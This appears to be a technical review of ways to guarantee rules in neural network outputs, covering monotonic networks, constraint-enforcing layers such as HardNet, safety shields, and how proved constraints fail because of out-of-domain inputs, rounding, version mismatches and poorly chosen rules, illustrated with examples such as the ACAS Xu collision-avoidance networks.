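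The table has no unconstrained network, so it doesn't show how the guarantee affects accuracy. Sivaraman and colleagues compared COMET with an unconstrained network and found that COMET reduced the squared error on fuel consumption from 9.33 to 8.81. On Boston house prices, with the rule that prices fall as crime rises, it reduced the error from 14.37 to 11.07. A true rule can improve accuracy because it stops the model from fitting noise. The unconstrained networks often broke the rules, with counterexamples for up to half of the data points on fuel consumption.

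### From monotonicity to a safety proof

A monotonic network can also make other properties easier to prove. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use one as a barrier certificate, a function of a system's state that is low in the starting states and high in the unsafe ones. They assume that the system preserves order, meaning that a larger state now leads to a state at least as large at the next step. In their motorway model, for example, more cars on the road now never lead to fewer cars later. They also assume that increasing any part of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe, as when a road is unsafe above a certain density of cars. Under these assumptions, they prove that the system is safe exactly when a monotonic certificate exists, so the search can be restricted to monotonic functions without ruling out any safe system.

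The method divides the state space into boxes and checks only their lowest and highest corners. In the simplest version, with levels γ ≤ δ < η, the conditions are:

B(highest corner) ≤ γ for every box that contains starting states
B(lowest corner) ≥ η for every box that contains unsafe states
for every box, if B(lowest corner) ≤ δ, then B(next state after the highest corner) ≤ δ

If a state x lies in a box and B(x) ≤ δ, then B is also at most δ at the box's lowest corner, because B is monotonic. By the third condition, B is then at most δ at the state that follows the highest corner. The state that follows x is no larger than that one, so B is at most δ there too. The system therefore never reaches a state where B exceeds δ, and B exceeds δ at every unsafe state. Checking two corners per box covers infinitely many states, and it requires only a simulator, not the equations of motion.

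The "max-monotone" network outputs the minimum of several one-dimensional networks with non-negative weights. One takes the largest state variable as its input, and each of the others takes the largest of several non-negatively weighted sums. Taking the minimum allows the network to represent non-convex functions, and networks of this kind can approximate any monotonic function with bounded slopes. Training ends with a proof if a loss on the corner conditions reaches zero, which may never happen.

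| System | State variables | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 2 | 9 | 5 seconds |
| Population model | 100 | 107 | 10 seconds |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Oscillators on a power-grid network | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |

Two earlier methods handled the population model with two variables, but neither finished within 12 hours with three. In all of these results, the number of queries is n + 3K + 1, where n is the number of variables and K is the certificate's lookahead in steps. The traffic proof used K = 50,000, so it partly relies on a long simulation from the worst starting state. A larger K allows much larger boxes. With K = 1, a traffic model with only two variables needed 103,000 boxes. The architecture also mattered: neither a plain network with non-negative weights nor a min-max network produced a certificate for 1,000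 traffic variables within 12 hours.

Running the simulator can't confirm that the system preserves order at every state. That assumption has to come from knowledge of the system, and the proof fails if the assumption is wrong.

### Credit scoring

Credit scoring already uses models that are guaranteed to be monotonic, mostly without neural networks. According to Tan, the usual pipeline first summarises a borrower's history in figures such as the average balance over recent months or the number of breaches of a limit, none of which falls when a past balance rises. Boosted decision trees with a monotonicity constraint on each feature then turn these figures into a risk score. Both stages are monotonic, so the whole pipeline is too. US supervisors expect risk models to be sound and explainable, but Tan notes that they don't require a score to be monotonic in every raw input. A credit bureau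 also holds a patent on monotonic recurrent networks, which process a history step by step. Tan reports that companies have used lattices in ranking systems.

Tan argues that a monotonic network should be compared with monotonic trees, not with an unconstrained network, because lenders can already get the guarantee from trees. In tests on synthetic data, a monotonic recurrent network mostly matched trees that used hand-made summaries. When the summaries weighted recent months badly, the network did better, and its probability of ranking a risky borrower above a safe one was up to 0.019 higher. For balances far above those in the training data, the trees' scores stopped changing, while the network still ranked borrowers by risk.

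## Can a final layer correct every output?

A network that is monotonic by construction stays monotonic whatever weights it learns. For rules about a single output, a designer can guarantee compliance without restricting the network. An ordinary network computes a raw output, and an enforcement layer then changes any output that violates the rule into one that satisfies it. The proof depends only on this layer, so it holds for a network of any size, with any weights and training data.

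### Boxes and single limits

For a box l ≤ y ≤ u, the layer can stretch a sigmoid over the permitted range. If z is the raw output, the layer returns

y = l + (u − l)/(1 + e^(−z))

With the gliding drone's limits of 0.181 and 0.193, the formula gives 0.187 at z = 0. The limits can also depend on the input, because the layer can calculate l(x) and u(x) before applying the formula.

Clipping is even simpler. The layer returns l if the raw output is below l, u if it is above u, and the raw output itself otherwise. Clipped outputs can reach the limits, which a sigmoid only approaches. However, clipping has a slope of zero outside the box. If the drone's raw output is 0.200 and the target is 0.190, the layer returns the upper limit, 0.193. Small changes to the weights don't change that output, so the example contributes nothing to the gradient.

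The loan rule needs only a one-sided clip. Let b(x) be −0.001 for applicants with no credit history and an income below 5,000 dollars, and infinite for everyone else. A layer that returns the smaller of f(x) and b(x) refuses everyone the rule covers and leaves all other scores unchanged. Since b(x) jumps at 5,000 dollars, the final score can jump there too, so the lender doesn't have to refuse people who earn slightly more.

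A linear limit on several outputs has the form a(x)·y ≤ b(x), where a(x) is a list of coefficients. Among all outputs that satisfy the limit, the layer returns the one nearest to the raw output f(x):

y = f(x) − a(x) · ReLU(a(x)·f(x) − b(x)) / ‖a(x)‖²

The ReLU measures how far the raw output overshoots the limit, and ‖a(x)‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. If there is no overshoot, the layer leaves the output unchanged. Otherwise, it moves the output at right angles to the boundary until the output reaches the boundary.

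Min and Azizan give an example with two outputs and the rule y_0 ≥ x·y_1. In the standard form, a(x) = (−1, x) and b(x) = 0. If the raw output at x = 1 is (3, 5), it breaks the rule because 3 is less than 5. The overshoot is −3 + 5 = 2 and ‖a‖² is 2, so the layer subtracts (−1, 1) and returns (4, 4).

### HardNet

With several limits, repairing one can break another. The nearest output that satisfies all of them generally has no simple formula, so the layer would have to solve an optimisation problem for every input, in training as well as in use. Min and Azizan's layer, HardNet, avoids this by returning a permitted output that need not be the nearest. For limits of the form b_l(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ b_u(x), it computes

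y = f + A⁺ · [ReLU(b_l − A·f) − ReLU(A·f − b_u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(A·Aᵀ)^(−1)

where f, A and the limits all depend on x. To see why this works, multiply both sides by A. Since A·A⁺ is the identity matrix, A·y equals A·f plus the bracket. The bracket raises every quantity that is too low to its lower limit, lowers every quantity that is too high to its upper limit, and leaves the rest alone.

In the household expenses example, a person with an income of 3,000 dollars may spend at most 3,000 in total and at most 150 on going out. Suppose the network predicts 300 dollars for going out and 1,400, 900, 500 and 400 for the four other kinds of expense. The total is then 500 too high and going out is 150 too high. HardNet's formula subtracts 150 from going out and 87.50 from each of the others, which brings both the total and going out exactly to their limits. If only the total had been 500 too high,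 the formula would have left going out unchanged and subtracted 125 from each of the other four.

The proof assumes that for every input, some output satisfies all the limits, and that A(x) has full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. A(x) therefore cannot have more rows than there are outputs, although each row may have both a lower and an upper limit.

The expense example violates this restriction if the designer also requires every expense to be at least zero. Without that requirement, if the network had predicted 1,800, 900, 450 and 50 dollars for the first four expenses, subtracting 87.50 from each would have made the fourth negative. With it, the designer has six quantities to control, the total and the five expenses, but only five outputs. HardNet's method has to change each quantity without changing the others, which is impossible here because the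 total can't fall while all five expenses stay the same. In the formula, A·Aᵀ no longer has an inverse.

### Universal approximation with the layer

Min and Azizan prove that HardNet can approximate any permitted function that the network could approximate without the layer. If the raw network lies within ε of a permitted target everywhere, its total expenses can overshoot their limit by at most 5ε, because the target's total doesn't overshoot. The same argument bounds every other overshoot by a multiple of ε. The correction is proportional to the overshoots, so the corrected output also lies within some multiple of ε of the target. This multiple stays finite over a closed, bounded domain if A(x) changes continuously, so a small enough ε gives any desired accuracy. The multiple can be large, though, where two limits nearly coincide.

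The layer also corrects the earlier approximation of x² by straight chords, which violated the rule f(x) ≤ x² almost everywhere. If the layer outputs the smaller of the chord's value and x², the result is exactly x², because the layer contains the formula for the upper bound.

### HardNet's experiments

Min and Azizan compared HardNet with a plain network, a network trained with a penalty, and DC3, an earlier method that reduces violations by taking gradient steps on the output.

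| Task and measure | HardNet | Plain network | Penalty | DC3 | Reference method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise limits: squared error | 0.16 | 1.85 | 2.36 | 1.15 | none |
| Largest violation | 0 | 3.16 | 3.70 | 2.31 | none |
| Optimisation: objective (lower is better) | −14.10 | −27.43 | −13.13 | −12.57 | −14.28 |
| Largest violation | 0 | 15.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacles: cost | 519 | 422 | 480 | 480 | 948 |
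| Largest violation | 0 | 157.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0 |

The first task was to learn a function on the interval from −2 to 2 whose output must avoid certain regions. The 50 training points all lay between −1.2 and 1.2. Outside that range, HardNet's limits kept its predictions near the true function, while the other networks extrapolated freely. The network trained with a penalty was less accurate and had a worse maximum violation than the one trained without it. The limits provide information about the parts of the domain without data, so this task favours any method that enforces them there.

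In the second task, the network predicted the solution of an optimisation problem with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, which is as many constraints as HardNet allows. The HardNet network came within about 1% of the conventional solver's objective and took 7 milliseconds on the test set, compared with 1,182 for the solver. Training took 22 minutes, compared with just over one minute for the plain network. The plain network's objective was much better than the solver's, but only because its answers violated the constraints.

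The third task was to steer a wheeled robot around two elliptical obstacles. Each obstacle has a barrier function, which turns safety over time into a linear limit on the robot's action in each state. The reference method, a standard safe controller, takes the action chosen by a controller designed without obstacles and, at every moment, replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies both limits. HardNet used the same limits, but its control cost was little more than half that of the reference method because it was trained to minimise the cost of whole trajectories.

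### Layers for more limits and other shapes

Later layers extend the method to more limits and to curved boundaries, but not all keep HardNet's exact guarantee. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction on the number of linear limits. *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (Constante Flores, Chen and Li, 2025) blends the network's output with a safe one. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) and *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) handle convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. *HardNet++* (Min, Azizan and two colleagues) and *ENFORCE* (Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, 2025) accept nonlinear equalities and inequalities.

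| Layer | Permitted outputs | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet | Linear limits | Exact | No more independent limits than outputs |
| CAffNet | Linear limits, any number | Exact | Enough time to check many combinations |
| Decision rules | Linear limits | Exact on a known input domain | A simple safe rule exists |
| Soft-radial projection | Convex set | Exact, strictly inside the set | A known point inside the set |
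| Πnet | Convex set | Equalities exact, inequalities in the limit | Enough steps |
| HardNet++ | Nonlinear limits | In the limit | Regularity conditions on the limits |
| ENFORCE | Nonlinear limits | Within a chosen tolerance | Raw output close enough to a permitted one |

CAffNet handles permitted regions with flat sides. In such a region, if the raw output breaks a limit, some permitted output lies where a group of limits hold with equality, and the group never needs more limits than the output has values. The layer calculates a candidate for every group up to that size, discards the candidates that break any limit, and returns the nearest one left. Where a group leaves room to move along a face or an edge, a second network chooses the position.

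A set of m limits can form up to 2^m − 1 groups. The household rules with non-negative expenses have seven one-sided limits and 119 groups, which are easy to check. Zhao and colleagues tested an optimisation problem with five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities. CAffNet satisfied all the limits and came within 2% of the solver's average objective, while HardNet, used outside the conditions its proof covers, broke almost every equality. But CAffNet took 1.3 seconds for 1,000 inputs, while HardNet took less than 2 milliseconds. A version of CAffNet that checks fewer groups took 0.7 seconds, and the solver took 26 seconds. Choosing the nearest candidate can also make the output jump when two candidates are equally near.

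Constante Flores and colleagues avoid this search by preparing a safe output in advance. They look for a linear rule Fx that satisfies all the limits for every x in the input domain. When the limits have fixed coefficients and the domain has flat sides, linear programming can find F, using much the same argument as Farkas' lemma in the solver-based methods. In use, the layer computes

y = (1 − α) · (network's output) + α · (safe output)

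with the smallest α that satisfies every limit. If y may not exceed 1, the network predicts 1.6 and the safe rule gives 0.4, then α = 0.5 and the result is exactly 1. A separate projection first makes the network's output satisfy any equalities, and the blend preserves them.

In tests on power grids, the method had to predict how to meet varying demand. On the largest grid, with 1,527 outputs and 1,044 inequalities, it broke no limits and its solutions cost 1% more than the optimum on average, compared with 12% more for the safe rule alone. Each prediction took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 5.5 for the commercial solver Gurobi. Gurobi was faster on four of the six problems, so a user could have run the solver for those instead. The guarantee also depends on demand staying in the range used to find F, which on the largest grid was within 10% of the usual values.

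### Guarantees in the limit

Πnet repeats two easy corrections until they give the same result. Such a method may never finish. For example, suppose two outputs must satisfy y_1 + y_2 = 2 and y_1 ≤ 0, and the raw output is (1, 1). Clipping y_1 gives (0, 1), which breaks the equality. The nearest point that satisfies the equality is (0.5, 1.5), which breaks the inequality. Repeating both steps gives (0.25, 1.75). Each round halves the violation, which is about 0.001 after ten rounds but never reaches zero.

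Πnet, by Grontas and colleagues, uses the more refined Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which approaches the nearest permitted output. It also satisfies the equalities exactly and the inequalities only in the limit. In their tests, the researchers counted an answer as correct if it violated no constraint by more than 0.001 and its objective was within 5% of the optimum. Πnet met both criteria on the vast majority of problems, including ones with 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities, where DC3's errors were too large for practical use. A violation of 0.001 may be acceptable for a power grid. If it isn't, a designer who has a proven bound on the remaining error can tighten each inequality by that bound, provided some output still satisfies the tightened constraints.

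Nonlinear constraints make even a single correction difficult. ENFORCE replaces the curved boundary with a straight one that touches it near the raw output, moves the output onto the straight one, and repeats. For the rule y² = 2 and a raw output of 1.5, the first step gives 1.4167, whose square is 2.007, and the second gives 1.414216, whose square is within 0.00001 of 2. But the method can't take a step from a raw output of 0, because y² has a slope of zero there. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann therefore prove convergence only for raw outputs that start close enough to a permitted one. The program stops when the violation falls below a chosen tolerance or after a maximum number of steps, so it can return an output that still breaks the rule. This violation is easy to detect because the program has just calculated its size, whereas violations between training points can go unnoticed.

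HardNet++ also uses linear approximations, but it takes smaller, damped steps. HardNet's formula moves the output parallel to the boundaries of the limits it already satisfies, which can keep it from ever reaching the permitted region when the boundaries are curved. Damping allows the output to move away from those boundaries. Min, Azizan and their colleagues prove that each step shrinks the violation by at least a fixed factor if the limits are smooth enough and the violation never levels off before it reaches zero.

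The second condition can fail in simple cases. Suppose a robot must stay outside the circle y_1² + y_2² = 1, and the raw output places it at the centre. The left-hand side has zero slope in every direction there, so the correction is zero and the layer leaves the robot at the centre of the obstacle. In the researchers' test, a robot had to plan ten moves around an elliptical obstacle. Even after 500 correction steps per plan, the plans satisfied the constraints very closely but not exactly. The largest error in the equations of motion was 0.058, and the largest violation of the obstacle rule was 0.006. The plans' objective value was on average 1.4% above the optimum, far better than the 13.6% for DC3.

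### Training through the layer

An exact layer guarantees the rule from the first training step, but it can make the data harder to fit. Under the earlier rule y_0 ≥ y_1, for example, the target for some input might be (6, 4), which is valid. If the raw output is (4, 6), the layer returns (5, 5). This is the closest boundary point to the target, so the output can only improve by leaving the boundary. But moving the raw output slightly towards the permitted region, say to (4.1, 5.9), still produces (5, 5). The gradient from this example is therefore zero, and training can stop at (5, 5) even though the layer would leave an output of (6, 4) unchanged. In practice, training on other examples changes the same weights and may move the raw output across the boundary.

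Schneider and Kuhn address this problem with a layer that never sends two raw outputs to the same place. The designer chooses an anchor point u_0 inside the permitted set. For a raw output u outside the set, the layer finds the point q where the line from u_0 to u leaves the set. If u is already permitted, then q = u. It then returns

y = u_0 + r · (q − u_0)

where r is a number below 1 that grows towards 1 as u moves away from the anchor. Suppose the permitted set is the interval from −1 to 1, the anchor is 0 and r = 0.1 + 0.9u²/(u² + 1). Raw outputs of 3 and 10 become 0.91 and 0.991, so a change in the raw output still changes the result. The layer can approach the limits but never reach them, and the gradient becomes small for very large raw outputs.

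The researchers tested this on a portfolio of eleven assets in which no asset may exceed 25%. They measured the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability. Their layer reached 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the nearest-point projection and 0.46 for an adapted HardNet, though HardNet's results varied widely between runs. In a second task, allocating vehicles to city zones, their layer, HardNet and DC3 all served 84% of demand, while the nearest-point projection served 72%. Lost gradients can therefore reduce performance, but how much depends on the task.

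### Logical rules

Some rules permit a set of outputs that isn't convex, and layers that assume convexity can't handle these rules. For example, if a song is by the Beatles, the music model must give a positive score to rock or pop and negative scores to the other three genres. It can give rock 1 and pop −3, or rock −3 and pop 1, but not the average of these, which is −1 for both.

MultiplexNet, which Hoernle and colleagues introduced in 2021, works with the options one at a time. The designer rewrites the rule as a list of cases joined by "or", each of which is a list of conditions joined by "and". For the Beatles rule there are two:

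rock > 0, and classical, electronic and metal < 0
pop > 0, and classical, electronic and metal < 0

The layer transforms the raw output differently for each case. Since e^z is positive for every z, the layer can use e^z for a score that must be positive and −e^z for one that must be negative. A selector, trained with the rest of the network, then chooses one of the cases. Every case satisfies the rule, so the result does too, even if the selector chooses poorly.

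The number of cases can grow quickly. A rule with ten separate conditions of the form "A or B" can turn into 2^10 = 1,024 cases. Goyal and colleagues describe MultiplexNet as relatively versatile but limited to formulas without "for every". It can still enforce the Beatles rule on every song, because the layer applies to each prediction as it is made. But it can't express monotonicity, which compares the predictions for all pairs of inputs.

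### Correction after training

If a layer can correct any output, a designer could train an ordinary network and add the correction afterwards. Goyal and colleagues compared this approach with SaDe, their solver-based method, on their classification tasks. Whenever the trained model chose a forbidden class, a program switched to the permitted class with the highest score. Accuracy was 83.0% on music genres, against 80.8% for SaDe, and 78.5% on loans, against 78.0%. The corrected predictions had no counterexamples, and training on the music data took 9 minutes instead of 52. Goyal and colleagues concede that SaDe has no advantage on these tasks.

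They argue that the approach isn't general, because it needs an obvious repair for every forbidden prediction. When predicted expenses exceed income, many repairs are possible. Shrinking every expense in proportion brings the total down to income, but it may leave spending on going out above its limit of 5% of income. In the earlier example, that spending would fall from 300 dollars to 257, still above the limit of 150. HardNet's formula satisfies both rules at once, so for linear limits the difficulty is finding an accurate repair. Subtracting 87.50 dollars from each of the other expenses obeys the rules, but there is no evidence in the data that households economise that way.

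Training with the layer in place lets the network adapt to the correction. When Zhao and colleagues added their layer only after training, their robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. Grontas and colleagues also warn that adding the layer afterwards can give worse results. Soft-radial projection is unsuitable for adding after training because it changes permitted outputs too, such as turning 0.5 into 0.14 in the example above.

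Switching classes probably worked well for Goyal and colleagues because the second-best class is often a sensible answer and the correction affects few predictions. Their accuracy figures also leave out test examples whose labels break the rule, where a correction is most likely to be needed. For a rule like theirs, correction after training is the easiest way to get a guarantee. There is more reason to train with the layer when the correction changes many outputs or when each action affects later ones.

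### Shields

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a system by trying actions and receiving rewards. A shield checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces it if it is unsafe. Min and Azizan describe some shields that decide when to switch to a backup controller using reachability analysis, which calculates the states the system could reach.

In the earlier example, a car must stay two metres from a wall. Its backup controller brakes as hard as possible, at 5 metres per second squared, and the shield checks the learned controller's action every half second. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from the wall and the learned controller proposes holding that speed, half a second later it would be 15 metres away, with 13 metres left to stop in, so the shield allows the action. At the next check, the same action would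 bring the car to 10 metres from the wall, with only 8 metres left to stop in. The shield switches to the backup controller instead, and the car stops 5 metres from the wall.

The shield approves an action only if the backup can still stop the car in time afterwards, so a safe action is always available. This works with any learned controller, even one that has barely started to learn. But the shield needs accurate information about the car's position and speed, which states are unsafe, how each action changes the state, and how well the backup works. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 16.7 metres to stop. The shield starts to brake 15 metres from the wall, so the car hits it.

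A cautious designer can assume the weakest braking that could occur. If that is 3 metres per second squared, the shield would already start braking at 20 metres, on dry roads as well as wet ones. Uncertainty about the environment therefore makes a sound shield more restrictive.

Min and Azizan object that shields separate learning from enforcement, which often hurts performance. Most shields aren't differentiable, so gradient descent can't take their interventions into account. Their robot experiment supports this objection for one kind of correction. The controller that picked the nearest safe action had a cost of 948, compared with 519 for the network trained through its safety layer. Both controllers relied on the same equation of motion, so training through the layer doesn't reduce what the designer has to know about the environment.

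## When does a proved constraint still fail in use?

A proved constraint can fail in use when the inputs, the arithmetic or the surroundings differ from those in the theorem. The shielded car hits the wall on a wet road because its safety proof, though correct, assumed stronger brakes than the car had. A constraint can also hold as proved and still fail to protect anyone if the rule itself was poorly chosen.

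### Inputs outside the proved domain

The line f(x) = 0.5x + 0.5 satisfies f(x) ≤ 1 for every x from 0 to 1. At x = 1.2 it returns 1.1 and violates the constraint. The proof is still correct, because it covered only inputs from 0 to 1.

Inputs outside the box are fairly common if its limits are the smallest and largest training values, as they are by default in SaDe and DeepSaDe. Suppose n training applicants and one new applicant come from the same population and all have different incomes. Each of the n + 1 people is equally likely to have the highest income, so the new applicant's income is above the upper limit with probability 1/(n + 1), and below the lower limit with the same probability. Goyal and colleagues trained DeepSaDe on 70% of their 492 loan applicants, or about 344 people, so the probability that a new applicant's income falls outside the limits is 2/345, or about 0.6%. If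 all 13 features varied like income, up to 7.5% of new applicants would fall outside the box. Yes-or-no features such as credit history lower this share, but it grows if incomes rise after the lender collects the data.

A program can detect these inputs by comparing each feature with its limits before the model runs. The lender can then send the application to a human. Another remedy is to prove the rule for wider limits, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate. If the line must stay at or below 1 up to x = 1.2 and still start at 0.5, its slope can be at most about 0.42, so its prediction at x = 1 falls from 1 to about 0.92.

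The program can also clip the input, replacing 1.2 with 1. This works if the rule limits only the output, but it can fail if the rule also depends on the clipped feature. Suppose the rule is that a household's predicted expenses can't exceed its income, and the lowest income in the training data is 1,000 dollars. If a new household earns 800 dollars, the program raises its income to 1,000 before running the model, which might then predict expenses of 950 dollars, more than the household earns.

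A fixed answer outside the domain can also be unsafe. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks cover distances up to 60,760 feet, and beyond that the system always answers "clear of conflict". Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found an encounter in which a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft from outside this range. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the slow aircraft still can't get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range, which would probably mean retraining the networks. Choosing limits therefore requires some knowledge of the inputs a network will receive in operation. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes this knowledge as crucial to most attempts to specify correct behaviour.

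### Rounding

Most proofs treat the network's values as real numbers, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits. In double precision it keeps 53 significant binary digits, so it can't store 2^53 + 1 and rounds it to 2^53. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the operations:

(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0

(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

A neuron adds up many products, and different hardware and software add them in different orders, which can change the rounding error. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines, and a rule proved for real numbers may fail on either. The risk is greatest where the model only just meets the rule, as the line above does at x = 1.

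*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises in exact arithmetic but can fall in 32-bit arithmetic. There, it equals 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The computer can't store the second denominator, 16.00000286, exactly and rounds it up to 16.00000381, which makes the quotient too small.

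A network with non-negative weights and SoftSign activations is monotonic in exact arithmetic, but it may not be when a computer rounds the results. ReLU avoids this problem because it involves no rounding. Multiplying by non-negative weights and adding the results also preserves order, because rounding to the nearest number never reverses the order of two numbers. This holds only if the computer adds the terms in the same sequence every time and no value becomes too large to store.

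Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether a cautious proof leaves enough slack to absorb rounding errors. The test used a certifier that is formally proved correct and computes in exact fractions. It calculates a limit on how fast the network's scores can change, then checks that the winning class leads by enough to survive a small change to the image. Murray found images that were certified as robust but that the 32-bit network classified differently after a permitted change. In normally trained networks, these failures involved changes of at most about 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual size of change, Murray found no failures among the test images. But someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. One network for small photographs lost less than two percentage points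 of accuracy when altered this way, but 370 (7.9%) of its certificates for ordinary test images were wrong.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 argument by Szász and colleagues that a verifier can be sound for the real-number model of a network but not for the network the computer runs.

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier editions of the VNN-COMP verification contest accepted counterexamples that met the task's conditions to within a fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.0001 would count as a counterexample to the rule f(x) ≤ 1 for the line above, even though the rule is true for every x from 0 to 1. The contest could then count both a proof of the rule and a counterexample to it as correct.

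Ladner and colleagues changed this in 2026. A counterexample's input must now meet the conditions exactly, and its output must break the rule when the organisers run the network in a fixed software environment. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of breaking the rule, the verifier that submitted it still gets its points, but competitors that claimed a proof are not penalised. Ladner and colleagues concede that the organisers' run also rounds numbers, so a borderline counterexample may be valid on one machine and not on another.

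### Proofs that allow for rounding

According to Murray's survey, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT all assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. Murray's method adds an allowance for rounding. Suppose the winning class has a computed lead of 0.5, rounding can shift any computed lead by at most 0.02, and no permitted change to the input can reduce the true lead by more than 0.4. The true lead is then at least 0.48 before the change and 0.08 after it. The computed lead after the change is at least 0.06, so the computer returns the same class.

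The table gives the share of test inputs for which this method proved that small changes don't alter the answer. For the last column, Murray reduced the allowance using measurements from a more precise run of the same network.

| Data | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
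| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The photographs lose the most because the rounding allowance grows with the size of the whole input, and photographs are large compared with the permitted change. The method takes a few milliseconds per input with 32-bit numbers but certifies nothing with 16-bit numbers. ERAN, the only other public verifier Murray found that allows for rounding in networks of this size, proved almost nothing on four of five image models in its 32-bit mode.

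These certificates cover small regions around single inputs, but a rule over a whole domain can use the same kind of allowance for rounding error. If rounding can shift the output by at most 0.0001 anywhere in the domain, a proof of f(x) ≤ 0.9999 in exact arithmetic guarantees f(x) ≤ 1 on the computer. Clipping the output in the last operation is simpler, because comparing two stored numbers involves no rounding.

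Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 small programs with known answers. On average, the verifiers were right on 11%, wrong on 3% and undecided on the rest. However, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that verification with a fixed number format and linear rules is NP-complete, the same complexity class as with exact arithmetic.

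The order of operations is still a problem. In slides, the car-parts maker Continental (2026) announced a verifier that can handle any order. Engineers can also use software libraries that always add in the same order, but according to *TAO* (2025), this reduces speed and takes engineering effort.

### The wrong version of the network

The verified network can also differ from the one in use for more ordinary reasons. Engineers usually export a trained network to another file format before verifying it, and George and colleagues warn that the conversion can change what the network computes. They also list mistakes in preparing the data, such as using the wrong padding convention. A proof about the wrong version is still valid for that version, but it may not hold for the network in use.

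Suppose the toy lender proves its rule for the score m − 5, with income m in thousands of dollars. If the deployed program passes the income in dollars, an applicant without credit history who earns 4,800 dollars scores 4,795 and gets the loan. Checking inputs against the proof's limits would catch this error, because the proof covered incomes only up to 20. Manino and colleagues cite conversion errors in ordinary software that led to the loss of a 370-million-dollar space rocket and to deaths caused by a faulty air-defence missile.

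Running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs can reveal such errors, though agreement on a sample doesn't prove that the versions are identical. TorchLean, by George and colleagues, is a stricter remedy that uses a single definition of the network for training, running and verification inside Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It can still call outside code for fast graphics processors, but marks that code as unverified.

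### Flawed rules

A model can satisfy a constraint trivially. A lender that refuses everyone satisfies the loan rule, and DeepSaDe's sushi networks satisfied theirs by giving everyone the same ranking. Low accuracy or an output that rarely changes is a sign of such a model. The user can add a second rule, such as approving every applicant who clearly qualifies, and require a proof of both.

A rule can also hold because its condition never applies. If the lowest income in the box is 6,000 dollars, no input satisfies "income below 5,000 dollars", and a verifier will prove the loan rule for any network. Specialists in formal verification call this vacuity. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues published an efficient way to detect it in 2001, and commercial model checkers, which verify hardware and software designs, now routinely check for it. For the loan rule, a solver can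 check for vacuity by searching the box for one input that satisfies the condition.

Sensible rules can contradict each other on some inputs. Suppose a model's total predicted expenses must not exceed income, no expense may be negative, and food must be at least 200 dollars. For a household that earns 150 dollars, no prediction satisfies all three. If the training data includes no such household, a training penalty for breaking the rules would not reveal the contradiction.

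If the rules allow no output for some input in the domain, a solver that searches for weights will find none, but it could also fail because it ran out of time or because the model was too simple. The user should therefore check the rules for such inputs without the model. If there is one, the user has to relax a rule or exclude that input from the domain. A rule can also clash with behaviour that the designers want, as ACAS Xu property 2 did.

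The most dangerous flaw in a set of constraints is leaving out the case that matters. None of the ten ACAS Xu properties requires the two aircraft to stay apart. Bak and Tran tested this requirement directly, defining a near-collision as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation. They divided all such states into about 1.27 million pieces and calculated backwards, second by second, which earlier states lead to them. To keep this manageable, they rounded each state to a grid before passing it to the networks, so they only had to run the networks on a finite list of inputs.

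The search usually found a near-collision within a minute, and replaying such encounters without the grid confirmed that the original networks had the same fault. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Both values describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran suspect this jump caused the failure.

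Random simulation would have been a poor substitute for the search. In encounters at equal altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced 17 near-collisions on average. In encounters where the aircraft were still losing vertical separation, most batches of 1.5 million produced none.

### Errors in the model of the world

Bak and Tran also proved safety for aircraft that fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies to the system with the grid, so a real aircraft would need the same rounding step. It also assumes that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, that the sensors are perfect and that the aircraft follows all advice exactly and immediately.

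Bak and Tran's analysis checks for near-collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each approach each other at 2,400 feet per second, so they can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, between two checks. Bak and Tran chose this simplification to make the method easier to present, and they point to known techniques for covering the time between checks.

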